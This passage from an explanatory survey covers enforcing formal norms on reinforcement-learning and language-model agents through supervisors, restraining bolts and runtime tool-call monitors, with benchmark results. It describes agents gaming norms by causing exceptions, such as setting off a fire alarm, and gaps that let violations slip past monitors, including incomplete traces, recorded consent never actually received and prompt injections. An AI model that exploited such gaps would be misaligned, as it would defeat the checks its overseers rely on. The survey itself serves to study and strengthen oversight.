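| Reach the market before sunset; below that, stay out of danger | 15.5 and 57.5 | Crosses the unavoidable dangerous area and avoids the other |
| Stay out of danger; if attacked there, unload | 2.9 and 67.7 | Unloads in the unavoidable area and avoids the other |
| Do not cut wood; from step 15, cutting is permitted when carrying none | 88.1, with −88.1 for the exception | Passes the first tree, cuts wood from the second, then stops cutting |

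In the first test, a merchant with only the norm about danger circled near its home until the game ended. Adding the higher-ranked duty to reach the market made it leave. Yet that duty has the lower weight, probably because the merchant already earns rewards at the market and needs little extra incentive to go there. The weights reflect how much pressure each norm needs in a particular environment, so an auditor who read them as a measure of importance would get the ranking backwards.

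For the two norms in the first test, the calculation took about two and a half hours on a server and needed up to 256 gigabytes of memory, although the map was small. In the worst case, the number of policies to consider grows exponentially with the number of states. The algorithm is also a form of value iteration, which normally requires the environment's transition probabilities, and an agent that learns by trial and error usually doesn't have them. Neufeld and colleagues call the computational demands steep. They also want to extend the method to neural networks, since it currently stores a separate value for every state and action.

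Designers can also repair an existing policy instead of training a new one. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2025) do this with obligations stated in a logic of expected utility.

### Training and filtering compared

The training-based methods can steer an agent away from traps long before it reaches them. But their guarantees are weaker in practice than in theory, because they hold for the optimal policy, which the agent may not have found. The 142 ghosts in the small maze show how large the gap can be. The supervisor's guarantee applies to the agent's actual decisions. If the supervisor has the right facts, the agent takes a forbidden action only when no action is permitted.

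The supervisor also responds better to new norms. In the large maze, Neufeld gave Pac-Man permission to eat the blue ghost but not the orange one:

| Method | Blue ghosts eaten in 1,000 games | Orange ghosts eaten |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor, agent trained only on the task | 831 | 0 |
| Norm-guided training, original features | 18 | 17 |
| Norm-guided training, features that distinguish colours | 813 | 20 |

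The supervisor applied the permission to eat blue ghosts at once. The agent trained with the norms could not learn it, because its features gave the number of nearby ghosts but not their colours. After Neufeld changed the features and retrained the agent, it ate blue ghosts freely but still ate 20 orange ones. An agent can't learn a norm that depends on a distinction missing from its inputs, but a supervisor can use its own labelling function to make that distinction.

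Restraining bolts partly solve the problem of missing inputs by passing the states of the automata to the agent. In the ordered version, each norm has its own Q-value, so designers can suspend a norm without retraining by setting its weight to zero, and restore it later, though they may need to recompute the other weights. Adding a completely new norm still requires training. The stored Q-values estimate outcomes under the agent's old policy, so its behaviour after a change may not be the best available under the new norms.

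Training also hides the reasons for a decision. A low Q_N shows that an action is likely to lead to violations, but not which norms the agent would break or why they apply. Neufeld proposes running the supervisor again whenever the agent chooses an action that breaks a norm, to produce a report like those from the Pac-Man tests. This would not explain why the agent had learned to choose that action.

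Using both methods gave the fewest violations in the large maze and the best overall results in the small one. Training keeps the agent out of many traps, and the supervisor prevents the remaining avoidable violations and records the unavoidable ones. The advantage shrinks when the norms change. The supervisor enforces the new norms immediately, but the agent's policy may keep choosing actions that the supervisor removes until it is retrained, as cautious Pac-Man's did.

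### When a violation lifts the ban

Exceptions can give an agent a way around a norm. Neufeld and colleagues tested two norm bases in which eating one ghost made it legal to eat more. Under "all-or-nothing", Pac-Man may not eat ghosts, but after the first violation he may eat any ghost for the rest of the game. Under "switch", he may then eat only ghosts of the same colour. The supervisor had to remember earlier violations to apply these rules, so the researchers added facts that persist from one step to the next.

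| Norm base | Violations in 1,000 games | Ghosts eaten | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vegan | 43 | 43 | 90.7% |
| All-or-nothing | 55 | 97 | 91.4% |
| Switch | 57 | 68 | 90.6% |

After breaking the norm, Pac-Man legally ate 42 ghosts under all-or-nothing and 11 under switch. A count of violations alone would exclude all of these ghosts. The total under all-or-nothing is more than twice the vegan figure.

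The number of violations also rose, from 43 in 1,000 games to 55 or 57. Neufeld and colleagues think that the extra points for ghosts eaten after the first violation affected learning, so that Pac-Man got into more situations where he could not avoid eating one. This is plausible, but chance could easily produce an increase of this size. They suggest preventing the agent from collecting rewards that result from a violation, which would remove the incentive whether or not the incentive explains the increase.

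### Arguments over whether a norm applies

Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, examines a related problem in which the agent may not need to break any norm. The problem arose during work on π-NoCCHIO, a system that combines a trained agent with advisers that argue about the norms. The advisers serve as the agent's conscience, as Jiminy Cricket does for Pinocchio, and represent stakeholders such as the user, the manufacturer and the police.

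Each adviser can offer arguments about whether a norm applies in the current situation, and some arguments defeat others. For example, if a taxi must not stop on the road, a passenger's sudden illness might be a reason to set the norm aside, but being in a tunnel might be a reason to apply it after all. A symbolic reasoning engine determines which arguments prevail, and the agent learns from the verdicts, as in norm-guided learning. Alcaraz tested the design on four versions of Taxi, a small driving game, and tracked rewards and violations during training.

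This approach makes exceptions explicit and lets people inspect the reasons for them. But if certain facts can defeat a norm, an agent may be able to bring those facts about. Alcaraz calls this gaming "norm avoidance" and compares it to reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward without doing what its designers intended.

Suppose a delivery robot may not use a private corridor unless the fire alarm is ringing, and the corridor is the shortest way to its destination. The robot could create this exception by setting off the alarm, then take the corridor without breaking the norm. Doing so would go against the norm's purpose, but a supervisor would allow it and norm-guided training would not penalise it.

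Training on the norms may even make such behaviour more likely. An agent that learns only its task has no reason to connect the alarm with the corridor, because the corridor is always open during training. An agent that trains under the norms can use the same foresight that keeps it out of traps to discover that ringing the alarm lets it take the short route without a penalty.

### Who is responsible for the exception?

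An agent can benefit from an exception without gaming the norm. If a real fire sets off the alarm, the robot may use the corridor. Similarly, the holiday-cottage norms permit a fence by the sea, so an owner who buys a seaside cottage for the view and then puts up a fence is simply using the exception. Someone who floods a field so that an inland cottage counts as being by the sea is gaming the norm.

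Alcaraz's test scenarios vary three conditions that bear on this distinction: whether the agent itself or something else defeats the norm, whether there is a fully compliant route to the goal, and whether the agent has another goal that it can reach only by passing through a state that defeats the norm. In the robot's case, this other goal could come from an instruction to test the fire alarm, which would give the robot a legitimate reason to cause the exception.

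A simple penalty for causing exceptions would be too crude because it would discourage the robot from testing the alarm as well as from misusing it. In an agent with ranked objectives, designers could place "do not cause exceptions" below the norms and any required duties, but above convenience. The robot would then test the alarm when told to, and would otherwise take the longer route. This requires a labelling function that distinguishes alarms set off by the robot from those set off by something else, which is harder than detecting that the alarm is ringing.

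## How are formal rules enforced on language-model agents?

Researchers apply formal checks to language-model agents when the agents call tools. Since 2025 they have tested these checks mainly on agents in simulated customer service, and also on coding, household and driving agents.

### Why the check sits at the tool call

An agent can agree to cancel a flight in countless wordings, but only a tool call changes the airline's database:

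cancel_reservation(reservation_id = "R2")

Each tool call contains a tool name from a fixed list and arguments with declared types, such as text or a number. A formal rule can refer to the name and the arguments without interpreting any prose.

Checking only tool calls misses harm that an agent does through what it tells a customer. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, tested their checker against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or other text that the agent reads. Of the attacks it missed, 82% involved no malicious tool call. Checking tool calls can also miss what a script does, because the record may show the call that runs it as a single event.

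### Engines that judge one request at a time

Engineers already use formal rules to control access to ordinary software. Cedar, for example, is a language for writing authorisation policies, which allow or deny a request based on who is making it, what they want to do and which resource it involves. In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) cite Cedar as an established approach for other software, but found that formal contracts had not yet become common for language-model agents.

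An allow-or-deny rule can stop a support agent from cancelling business-class tickets, but it can't by itself require one call to come before another, because it applies only to the current request. To enforce an order, engineers would have to store the history elsewhere and supply a fact such as "already retrieved" with each request. The systems below include the history in the check.

### A cancellation rule in two logics

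Suppose an airline's written policy requires an agent to retrieve a reservation before cancelling it. To check this, a program needs a trace, which is the ordered record of the agent's tool calls with their arguments and results. First-order logic can make statements about all the calls in a trace:

∀c [ cancel(c) → ∃g ( retrieve(g) ∧ g ≺ c ∧ id(g) = id(c) ) ]

In words, every cancelling call c follows a retrieving call g with the same reservation ID. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) uses rules in this style. One requires that, before cancelling a reservation, the agent call a tool that confirms none of the reservation's flights has already been flown.

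Engineers can also write the rule in LTLf, the logic behind restraining bolts:

G ¬cancel ∨ (¬cancel U retrieve)

This means that the agent never cancels a reservation before it has retrieved one. The formula does not include reservation IDs, so an agent could retrieve reservation R1 and then cancel R2 without violating it. Xiao and colleagues avoid such problems by letting each proposition stand for a small test, such as whether an argument equals a stored value or whether a refund is at most $42.

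The two formulas cover only part of what an airline would want. An agent that retrieves a reservation and then cancels it satisfies both, even if the ticket does not qualify for cancellation. The norm base also needs rules about eligibility.

### One call from request to verdict

*VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that works in four steps. For example, an agent might retrieve reservation R1 and then ask to cancel R2.

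1. **Interception.** Software outside the agent pauses the call before it runs. The coding agent Claude Code has a hook that can deny a call at this point, and a gateway can hold requests made through the Model Context Protocol.
2. **Translation into facts.** The monitor turns each call into an event with a name, named arguments, a status and a limited record of the output. Here event 1 is a successful retrieval with ID R1, and event 2 is a proposed cancellation with ID R2.
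3. **Evaluation.** The rule requires an earlier retrieval with ID R2. The monitor sends this requirement and the facts to an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical and arithmetical conditions can all be true together. They can't, so the solver returns "unsatisfiable".
4. **Verdict.** The monitor blocks the call. The solver also identifies a smallest set of conditions that conflicts with the facts, which points to event 2. The surrounding system can then stop the run, ask the user, or return to an earlier state and let the agent plan again.

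The agent's language model is not used in the evaluation, so an attacker cannot change the solver's verdict on a given trace by misleading the agent. However, the verdict depends on the trace being complete. VIGIL treats anything missing from the trace as not having happened, because otherwise it could not conclude that the agent never retrieved R2.

### What the designs can express and when they act

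*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) builds each rule from three parts: a trigger, a condition and a response. In one example, the trigger is a money transfer, the condition is that the recipient is not a family member, and the response is to ask the user for confirmation. Other responses are to stop, to run a predefined action, or to make the language model reconsider. A programmer writes the condition as a function that can search the agent's history. AgentSpec can therefore enforce an order of calls, but that logic is in the function's code, not in the short rule that people read.

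Agent-C, a system by Kamath and colleagues, has operators for temporal order, such as "before" and "after". It can also look up facts that are not in the trace. For example, one shop policy requires refunds to go to the original payment method or an existing gift card, so Agent-C checks the shop's records to see how the customer paid.

Agent-C works while the model is generating a call. Language models write in small units called tokens, and open-weight models let outside software control the choice of each token. When the model has written a complete call, a solver checks it. If the call breaks a rule, Agent-C discards its tokens and lets the model try again from the start of the call. Commercial providers don't give outside software enough access for this, so with their models Agent-C sends the whole request again. If the model has not produced an acceptable call after a fixed number of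 attempts, Agent-C records an error message instead.

An agent cannot violate a rule such as "after opening a file, close it" before the session ends. Agent-C therefore allows a call if the trace so far, including that call, could still be completed in a way that satisfies all the rules.

ContrAgent, the system by Xiao and colleagues, divides each rule into an assumption about the environment and a guarantee by the agent. For example, the assumption may be that a service supplies valid authorisation data, and the guarantee that the agent issues refunds only within the authorised limit. If something goes wrong, ContrAgent reports which of the two failed. Each part corresponds to an automaton, as in a shield. ContrAgent updates the automata after every event, and the work per event does not grow with the length of the trace. It can also search its rules for conflicts before the agent runs.

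ShieldAgent extracts its rules from written policy documents. Xiao and colleagues describe the result as probabilistic rule circuits, so ShieldAgent's judgments are probabilistic. The other systems here instead check whether a rule holds on the recorded facts.

Soteria, by He and colleagues, looks further ahead than a step-by-step filter. A language model first writes a plan with branches. Suppose the plan is to retrieve a customer's reservation, calculate how long ago it was booked, cancel it if that was within 24 hours, and otherwise refuse. A program verifier rejects this plan before any tool runs, because one branch cancels the reservation without checking whether any of its flights has already been flown.

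The verifier also proves that each call will meet the tool's own requirements. If Σ describes every situation the plan may have reached, g is the condition for taking a branch and P is what the tool requires, it must prove

Σ ∧ g → P

Soteria also checks that the plan can't get stuck, so the branches must cover every case. The planner has eight retries to repair a faulty plan. If no version passes every check, Soteria uses the strongest partly verified plan. Whether or not the plan is fully verified, a monitor checks each call as the agent runs, because the agent may depart from the plan.

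The table gives the cancellation rule in each system's style, slightly simplified:

| System | The cancellation rule | When the system acts |
|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | trigger: cancel; check: not yet retrieved; enforce: stop | Before the call runs |
| Agent-C | Before(cancel(id = x), True, retrieve(id = y), x == y) | While the model generates the call |
| VIGIL | prec(cancel ∧ id = x, retrieve ∧ id = x) | Before the call runs |
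| ContrAgent | G ¬cancel ∨ (¬cancel U retrieve), plus a test of the ID | Before the call runs, or on a recorded trace |
| Soteria | ∀c [ cancel(c) → ∃g ( … ) ], as above | Before the first call, then before each call |

### Agent-C on customer-service tasks

τ-bench, a widely used benchmark, simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. One language model plays the customer, and the agent under test must follow a written policy while reading and changing a database. Kamath and colleagues used 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. "Conformance" is the share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule. "Utility" is the share that it also completed.

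| Model and domain | No guard: conformance / utility | AgentSpec | Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, retail | 38% / 26% | 84% / 37% | 100% / 53% |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35% / 17% | 79% / 39% | 100% / 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93% / 77% | not tested | 100% / 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70% / 42% | not tested | 100% / 44% |
| GPT-5, retail | 92% / 71% | not tested | 100% / 74% |
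| GPT-5, airline | 71% / 38% | not tested | 100% / 43% |

Blocking calls did not reduce utility, partly because the agent could try again. For example, an agent that asked for order details too early could authenticate the customer and then continue. The utility measure also counts a task completed with a violation as a failure, which favours guards. DynaGuard, a guard that uses a language model as a judge, reached 77% conformance with Qwen3-32B in retail, but utility fell to 10%.

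The researchers also wrote 17 retail tasks in which the customer tries to get something the policy forbids. Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harmful sequence of calls in five of them without a guard and in none with Agent-C.

The checks slowed Qwen3-32B on the ordinary tasks, from an average of 333 seconds per task without a guard to 409 with AgentSpec and 480 with Agent-C.

### What "100% conformance" means

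In the Agent-C experiments, every recorded sequence of tool calls satisfied the rules that Kamath and colleagues had encoded. This follows largely from the design, because Agent-C allows a call only if the solver finds it compatible with those rules. The researchers prove this property, so the experiments mainly confirm that the implementation works as intended.

The figure does not measure task success. With Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke no encoded rule in the airline tasks but failed to complete more than half of them. An agent that refused every request would also break no rule, unless a rule required it to act.

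It also does not show that the encoded rules capture the whole written policy, or that the facts in the trace are true. For example, some τ-bench actions require the customer's explicit consent. Kamath and colleagues added a tool, "action_confirmed", that records this consent. The solver checks this record rather than the customer's messages, so an agent that recorded consent without receiving it could pass the check.

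The proof that whole sessions comply covers only sessions that end normally. If the agent tries to finish while an "after" duty is unmet, Agent-C ends the session in an error state. It can detect the missing action but can't force the model to perform it.

### How much does a verified plan add?

He and colleagues tested Soteria on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. The table shows the share of 50 airline tasks that each agent completed without a violation, with the total number of violations in brackets:

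| Model | No guard | AgentSpec | Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 34% (29) | 50% (8) | 60% (0) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 28% (25) | 36% (14) | 62% (0) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30% (28) | 26% (21) | 70% (0) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52% (11) | 56% (7) | 88% (0) |

On 114 retail tasks, Soteria raised Claude Opus 4.6's success rate from 46.5% to 90.4%. Even ignoring violations, Opus completed only 53.5% of these tasks without a guard, so the gain can't come only from avoiding violations.

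The runtime monitor removed most of the violations. With verified plans but no monitor, GPT-5.4-mini still committed 12 violations in the airline tasks and Gemini 3 Flash committed 22. Adding the monitor cut both numbers to zero and raised success from 50% to 60% for GPT-5.4-mini and from 38% to 62% for Gemini 3 Flash. The experiment did not test Soteria's monitor without a plan, so it does not show how much the plan adds once the monitor is in place.

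Soteria did less well on Toolathlon, a benchmark of long tasks with files and other software. Without a guard, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 30.2% of 43 tasks, but only 11.6% of the 43 without a violation. With Soteria, it completed fewer tasks overall (18.6%), but all of them without a violation.

He and colleagues report that the monitor adds negligible delay. Planning is more expensive because Soteria writes a new plan at each turn of a conversation. For Claude Opus 4.6, the average airline task cost $0.80 with Soteria and $0.32 without a guard.

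Soteria and Agent-C both had zero violations, but only of the rules that had been encoded. Soteria's researchers spent a few hours per benchmark preparing 24 to 41 formulas. While auditing the results, they corrected some wrongly encoded rules and added missing ones.

### Safety without refusing everything

A guard can also fail by blocking legitimate requests. Xiao and colleagues measured both kinds of error on SOPBench, which covers customer service in seven domains, from banking to healthcare. Under the written procedure, the agent should complete some tasks and refuse others. The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

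| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No procedure | 91% | 32% | none |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.9 seconds |
| Second language model as judge | 24% | 98% | 1.3 seconds |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.1 seconds |

The language-model judge blocked as many forbidden tasks as ContrAgent, but also blocked most legitimate ones. With a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, putting the procedure in the prompt blocked only 45% of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still blocked 98%. However, SOPBench suits formal rules unusually well because it supplies each procedure as an explicit set of constraints, whereas a company's written policy usually has to be interpreted first.

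On AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injections, ContrAgent cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-4o from 47.7% to 11.1%, while the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 72.6% to 71.8%. The researchers replayed recorded runs and did not test how the agent would respond to a block. They also used the benchmark's reference solutions to identify legitimate recipients, and a deployed system would need another way to identify them.

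Counts of violations can also give minor rules too much weight. Xiao and colleagues checked recorded τ²-bench runs. In 97–99% of those in which Claude 3.7 achieved the right result, the agent had written to the customer and called a tool in the same turn, which the policies forbid. This breach counts the same as an unauthorised refund unless designers rank or weight the rules.

### Checks for code, robots and third-party skills

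Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on 750 risky coding tasks. The agent tried to run code in 422 of them, and the rules flagged 333 of these programs. Most of the 89 unflagged programs did not contain the requested flaw. The researchers inspected the flagged programs by hand and let 58 through as harmless, so some of the protection depended on human review.

For a simulated household robot, AgentSpec prevented every hazardous task in ten categories. Without it, the robot carried out up to 79% of the hazardous tasks in a category. With AgentSpec, the share of safe tasks the robot completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. In eight driving scenarios, the rules prevented every traffic violation. Evaluating the conditions took about 1 to 3 milliseconds for the household and coding agents, whose tasks took roughly 10 and 25 seconds.

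VIGIL is meant for "skills", packages of instructions, scripts and tools that companies supply to agents. In one recorded run, an agent processed dashcam video to identify moving objects. The skill's specification required the agent to validate its estimate of the camera's motion, but the agent used the estimate to produce the final image mask without validating it. Each call was acceptable in isolation and the final output passed its format check, so the missing step was visible only in the whole trace.

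On 152 labelled runs, VIGIL detected 95.8% of the violations, and 89.6% of its alarms were correct. Its F1 score, which combines these two measures, was 15.8 points higher than the best baseline's in a comparison that included AgentSpec. Li and colleagues also confirmed violations in 34 of 216 runs that used skills from NVIDIA and other suppliers. One of these runs exposed a defect in the specifications of NVIDIA's skills, which the company acknowledged. Logging programs replaced external software in the 216 runs, so the study tested VIGIL's verdicts without blocking live actions.

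### Can one kind of rule cover everything?

In *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, Ferrando (2026) argues that different rules need different kinds of monitor. In the paper's example, an agent repairs a computer system and then sends an external report. A temporal monitor requires recent approval and a recent backup before the repair. This monitor receives only true-or-false facts, so a second monitor checks the report's text and destination.

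Ferrando tested both on seven scripted sequences with 28 safe and six unsafe requests:

| Active monitors | Unsafe requests carried out | Safe requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 0 |
| Temporal only | 2 | 0 |
| Report only | 2 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

The temporal monitor missed a forbidden destination and a secret that an earlier component had mislabelled as harmless. The report monitor missed a repair without approval and one with outdated approval. The experiment shows that a monitor can't enforce a rule about information it never receives. It doesn't rule out a single language that could express both rules. VIGIL's language, for example, combines order with patterns in a call's text.

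In another test, the agent had approval for incident A but tried to send a report about incident B. When Ferrando removed the incident numbers from the events, the monitor accepted the approval for A as approval for B. The LTLf formula for cancellations has the same weakness if it omits the reservation ID.

A monitor also needs to distinguish attempts from completed actions. Suppose the rule is "never request a repair without approval", and the monitor evaluates it on all attempts. One forbidden attempt would violate the rule permanently, even though the system blocked the repair, and the monitor would then reject every later request, including approved ones. ContrAgent avoids this by removing a blocked call from its trace. Resetting the whole monitor would be unsafe, because it could erase the record of an approval or its later withdrawal.

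Ferrando proves that blocking prevents unsafe effects under four conditions:

- Every action that has an effect passes through a checkpoint.
- The system handles checks and actions one at a time, so nothing changes between a check and the action it allows.
- The monitor rejects every unsafe request.
- A rejection or a failed check actually stops the action.

These conditions matter for the other systems too. Agent-C, for instance, assumes that no other process changes the tools' data. If another employee edits an order between the check and the tool call, the verdict could become invalid.

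### Why did the gates on τ²-bench fail?

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) found no significant benefit from checks placed before database changes on τ²-bench. The study used 2,160 simulated conversations with GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini. Without checks, 19.3% of airline conversations and 0.8% of retail ones included a database change when the agent should have made none.

Im compared these runs with runs under the strictest checks. For GPT-4.1-mini in the airline tasks, 11 forbidden changes occurred only without the checks and four only with them. For GPT-4.1, there were nine of each. In retail, where there was little to prevent, GPT-4.1 made the right decision about changing the database only without the checks in 17 cases and only with them in four. None of these differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

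The checks relied on a language model's judgment instead of formal rules like those in Agent-C and Soteria. GPT-4.1-mini read a summary of the conversation and judged whether each proposed change was justified. Another difference was that only the strictest setting could block a change. One of the other settings only recorded the objection, and another asked the agent to revise its request up to twice and then let it through.

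Third, the summary left out important facts. It covered at most the last 20 messages, with only the first 800 characters of each, and shrank to eight messages if it became too long. In one retail conversation, the order's status began at character 950 of a tool's output, so the summary omitted it. The verifier rejected a legitimate change five times because it could not confirm the status, and the system then ended the conversation. In another, the summary omitted the step in which the customer proved their identity. Im confirmed the defect in these conversations but did not measure how much of the overall result it explains.

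Im used the study's rule-based component to evaluate finished conversations, not to block calls. The rule compares whether a task called for a database change with whether one occurred. In a sample of 120 conversations, two human annotators confirmed 11 forbidden changes. The rule caught all 11, while a GPT-4.1-mini judge passed all of them. One was a cancellation that the airline's policy did not allow, in a polite conversation that seemed to go well.

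The rule is too simple to replace a full check. It caught only 24 of the 53 wrong decisions about database changes that the annotators found in the sample. Most of those it missed were changes the task called for but with the wrong content or timing. The rule also relies on the benchmark's answer key, so a company would have to specify in advance which types of request should lead to a change.

Im's results are therefore not evidence against formal rules. They are also not directly comparable with the other results, because Im counted changes that the benchmark's answer key did not allow, whereas Kamath and colleagues and He and colleagues counted breaches of rules they had written. If their rules omitted a condition for cancelling a ticket, a wrongful cancellation would count as a failed task but not as a violation.

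Replacing the language-model verifier with a solver would not have supplied the facts missing from the summary. If the solver treated anything missing as not having happened, it would also have rejected the customer who had already proved their identity.

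## What can be done when blocking an action is not enough?

A filter works when the agent has at least one acceptable action, but it can't determine what to do when every available action breaks a norm. It also does little when the agent ought to do something it has not proposed. For example, if the agent should report an accident, blocking its other actions does not get the accident reported.

### Choosing the lesser evil

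When the Pac-Man supervisor finds no compliant action, it gives each available action a score. Neufeld and colleagues compute the score in four steps:

1. Take one available action and temporarily add the fact that this action is obligatory.
2. Run the theorem prover and read its log, which classifies every rule as applied, defeated or discarded. Assuming a duty to go west, for example, defeats the ban on going west.
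3. Calculate score = rules applied − rules defeated. Discarded rules, whose conditions do not hold, don't count.
4. Repeat this for the other actions and keep those with the highest score. If several actions tie, the trained policy picks the one with the highest Q-value.

The idea comes from a principle of economy, which is to prefer the norm that conflicts with the fewest others. Kumārila, a seventh-century Indian philosopher, discussed this principle as a way to resolve conflicts among the commands of the Vedas.

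In one of the saved violation reports, Pac-Man has a scared ghost directly to his east and another just around the corner to the northwest. He can go east, go west or stop. Going east takes him into the first ghost, going west brings him within reach of the second, and if he stops, the first ghost may walk into him. Each action defeats one prohibition, so all three have the same score and the policy's own preference determines which one he takes.

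Neufeld and colleagues then added a contrary-to-duty obligation, modelled on Forrester's gentle murder, that requires Pac-Man to stand still if he does eat a ghost. They added rules by which a duty to move towards a nearby scared ghost implies a duty to eat it. When the supervisor assumes that Pac-Man must go west, it derives that he will eat a ghost and therefore ought to stand still, so going west breaks this second norm too.

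The table counts only the two norms and leaves out the auxiliary rules that connect positions, moves and eating.

| Action | Do not eat ghosts | If you eat one, stand still | Score with the first norm | Score with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East | defeated | defeated | −1 | −2 |
| West | defeated | defeated | −1 | −2 |
| Stop | defeated | applied | −1 | 0 |

Only "stop" remains. If Pac-Man has moves that comply with the ban on eating ghosts, he must still choose one of them, and the second norm affects his choice only when he has none. Neither kind of LTL specification could express this preference. However, Neufeld and colleagues demonstrated the behavior only in this one saved state and did not measure it over many games.

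### What a count of rules leaves out

The score treats all violations as equally serious. Suppose a delivery vehicle can't stop in time, and can either carry on and hit a pedestrian or swerve across a solid line and onto a lawn. Separate norms forbid hitting pedestrians, crossing solid lines, and driving on lawns. Carrying on breaks one norm and swerving breaks two, so the procedure selects hitting the pedestrian.

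The result also depends on how the engineers divide up the norms. If they replaced the first norm with separate bans on hitting, injuring and endangering people, hitting the pedestrian would break all three.

| Norms protecting the pedestrian | Score for carrying on | Score for swerving |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 − 1 = 1 | 1 − 2 = −1 |
| 2 | 2 − 2 = 0 | 2 − 2 = 0 |
| 3 | 2 − 3 = −1 | 3 − 2 = 1 |

Two teams that agree completely about what the vehicle should avoid could therefore get opposite decisions.

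The superiority relation in defeasible deontic logic decides between rules with contradictory conclusions, such as a duty to photograph and a duty not to. It does not resolve the conflict between a ban on carrying on and a ban on swerving. These bans do not contradict each other, and they conflict only because the vehicle has no third option.

### Ranking and weighing violations

The answer-set method of Hatschka and colleagues lets designers state how serious each violation is. Every norm gets a weight w and a level l. For each possible outcome, the solver adds up the weights of the broken norms on each level:

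cost at level l = sum of w over the broken norms on level l

It compares penalties at the highest level first and looks at lower levels only to break ties. Suppose the pedestrian norm is on level 3 and the other two are on level 2, all with a weight of 1. At level 3, carrying on has a penalty of 1 and swerving has none, so the vehicle swerves. Splitting the pedestrian norm into three would raise the penalty for carrying on to 3 without changing the decision.

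Levels don't allow trade-offs, because no number of minor violations can outweigh one major violation. Designers who want trade-offs put the norms on the same level and weight them. For example, if three obligations together matter as much as a fourth, each of the three gets a weight of k and the fourth gets 3k. The splitting problem then returns, unless whoever splits a norm also divides its weight among the parts.

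To assign levels, designers first list which obligations outrank which others. The least important obligations go on level 2, those just above them on level 3, and so on. Level 1 is for constraints that stop the solver from deriving duties that no norm requires.

Hatschka and colleagues tested the ranking with a norm base called "weak vegan". Its most important norm forbids Pac-Man from eating the blue ghost. The lower-ranked norms are a ban on eating the orange ghost, which lapses once Pac-Man has eaten any ghost, and a duty to stop for one move after eating a ghost. They ran 1,000 games with each norm base.

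| Norm base | Blue ghosts eaten | Orange ghosts eaten | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vegan | 13 | 18 | 91.2% |
| Weak vegan | 2 | 43 | 89.9% |

The drop from 13 blue ghosts eaten to 2 suggests that the ranking worked. When trapped between the two ghosts, Pac-Man should now eat the orange one. Eating some of the extra orange ghosts was probably legal, since the ban on eating them ends after Pac-Man eats the first ghost.

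The evidence that the solver outperforms the original supervisor is weaker. Under the vegan norms, Pac-Man ate 31 ghosts with the solver and 43 with the supervisor, a difference that could be due to chance. Under the vegetarian norms, he ate one blue ghost in 1,000 games with the solver. Hatschka and colleagues compared this with an early test of the supervisor, in which he ate one in 100 games, but in a later test of 1,000 games with the supervisor he ate none. The solver was faster, and its running time under the vegan norms averaged 6.7 seconds, compared with 10.1 for the supervisor.

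Ordered restraining bolts rank norms in a similar way during training. Hatschka and colleagues' method makes all obligations comparable, but they acknowledge that some norm systems may lead to outcomes that cannot be ranked against each other.

### Stopping or asking a person

A layer that cannot rank the options could stop the agent, but stopping has consequences too. The trapped Pac-Man may eat a ghost by standing still, and a car that stops on a motorway is a hazard. Stopping is a safe default only where doing nothing breaks no norm, or breaks a less important norm than the alternatives would.

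The layer can also hand the decision to a person. De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, wrote such a rule for a humanoid robot that leads exercise sessions for patients with diabetes. If a patient cares about privacy, the robot closes the door before the session. If the room is 26 °C or warmer, it asks the patient for permission to leave the door open. If the patient refuses, exercising would be unsafe with the door closed and would violate the patient's privacy with it open, so the robot closes the door, alerts a nurse and does not start the session.

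This works because the session can wait. In an emergency, the nurse might arrive too late, so the robot would also need a rule for what to do if nobody responds.

### Duties that a filter cannot produce

A filter can enforce an immediate duty if the agent chooses from a short, fixed list of actions. When the theorem prover shows that an action is obligatory, the Pac-Man supervisor can remove all the others. A language-model agent writes its own tool calls, so a monitor could block every call the agent makes without getting it to write the required one.

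Computer scientists distinguish between safety and liveness properties. Classical shields enforce safety properties, which rule out bad events, while a liveness property requires that something good eventually happens.

| Property | Definition | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | if ¬P(σ), then some finite σ′ ⊑ σ exists such that ¬P(τ) for every τ with σ′ ⊑ τ | every violation happens at a definite point, and nothing later can repair it |
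| Liveness | for every finite σ, some τ exists with σ ⊑ τ and P(τ) | however the run begins, it can still turn out well |

"Never send a message after reading a file" is a safety property, and "eventually notify the security officer" is a liveness property.

The classic result on enforcement comes from Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), which considers monitors that observe a program's steps and halt the program if its next step would break a rule. Such a monitor has no information about what the program will do later. The program might stop at any point, so the monitor can let an incomplete run continue only if that run is already acceptable. If the monitor halts the program, it rules out every possible continuation. These monitors can therefore enforce only safety properties.

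Schneider gives the example of a seller whose customer has paid for a service. A monitor can stop the seller from doing anything else before delivering the service, but it cannot guarantee delivery, because the seller can stop working.

### What a deadline changes

As with shields, a deadline turns a duty into a safety property. If an agent must notify the security officer within 60 seconds of installing software, the monitor can start a timer at the installation and report a violation if the agent hasn't sent the notification when the time runs out.

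This makes the duty checkable, but a monitor that can only halt the agent can't enforce it. Schneider points out that halting a program does not stop the clock. If the monitor halts the agent after 59 seconds, the deadline still passes without a notice.

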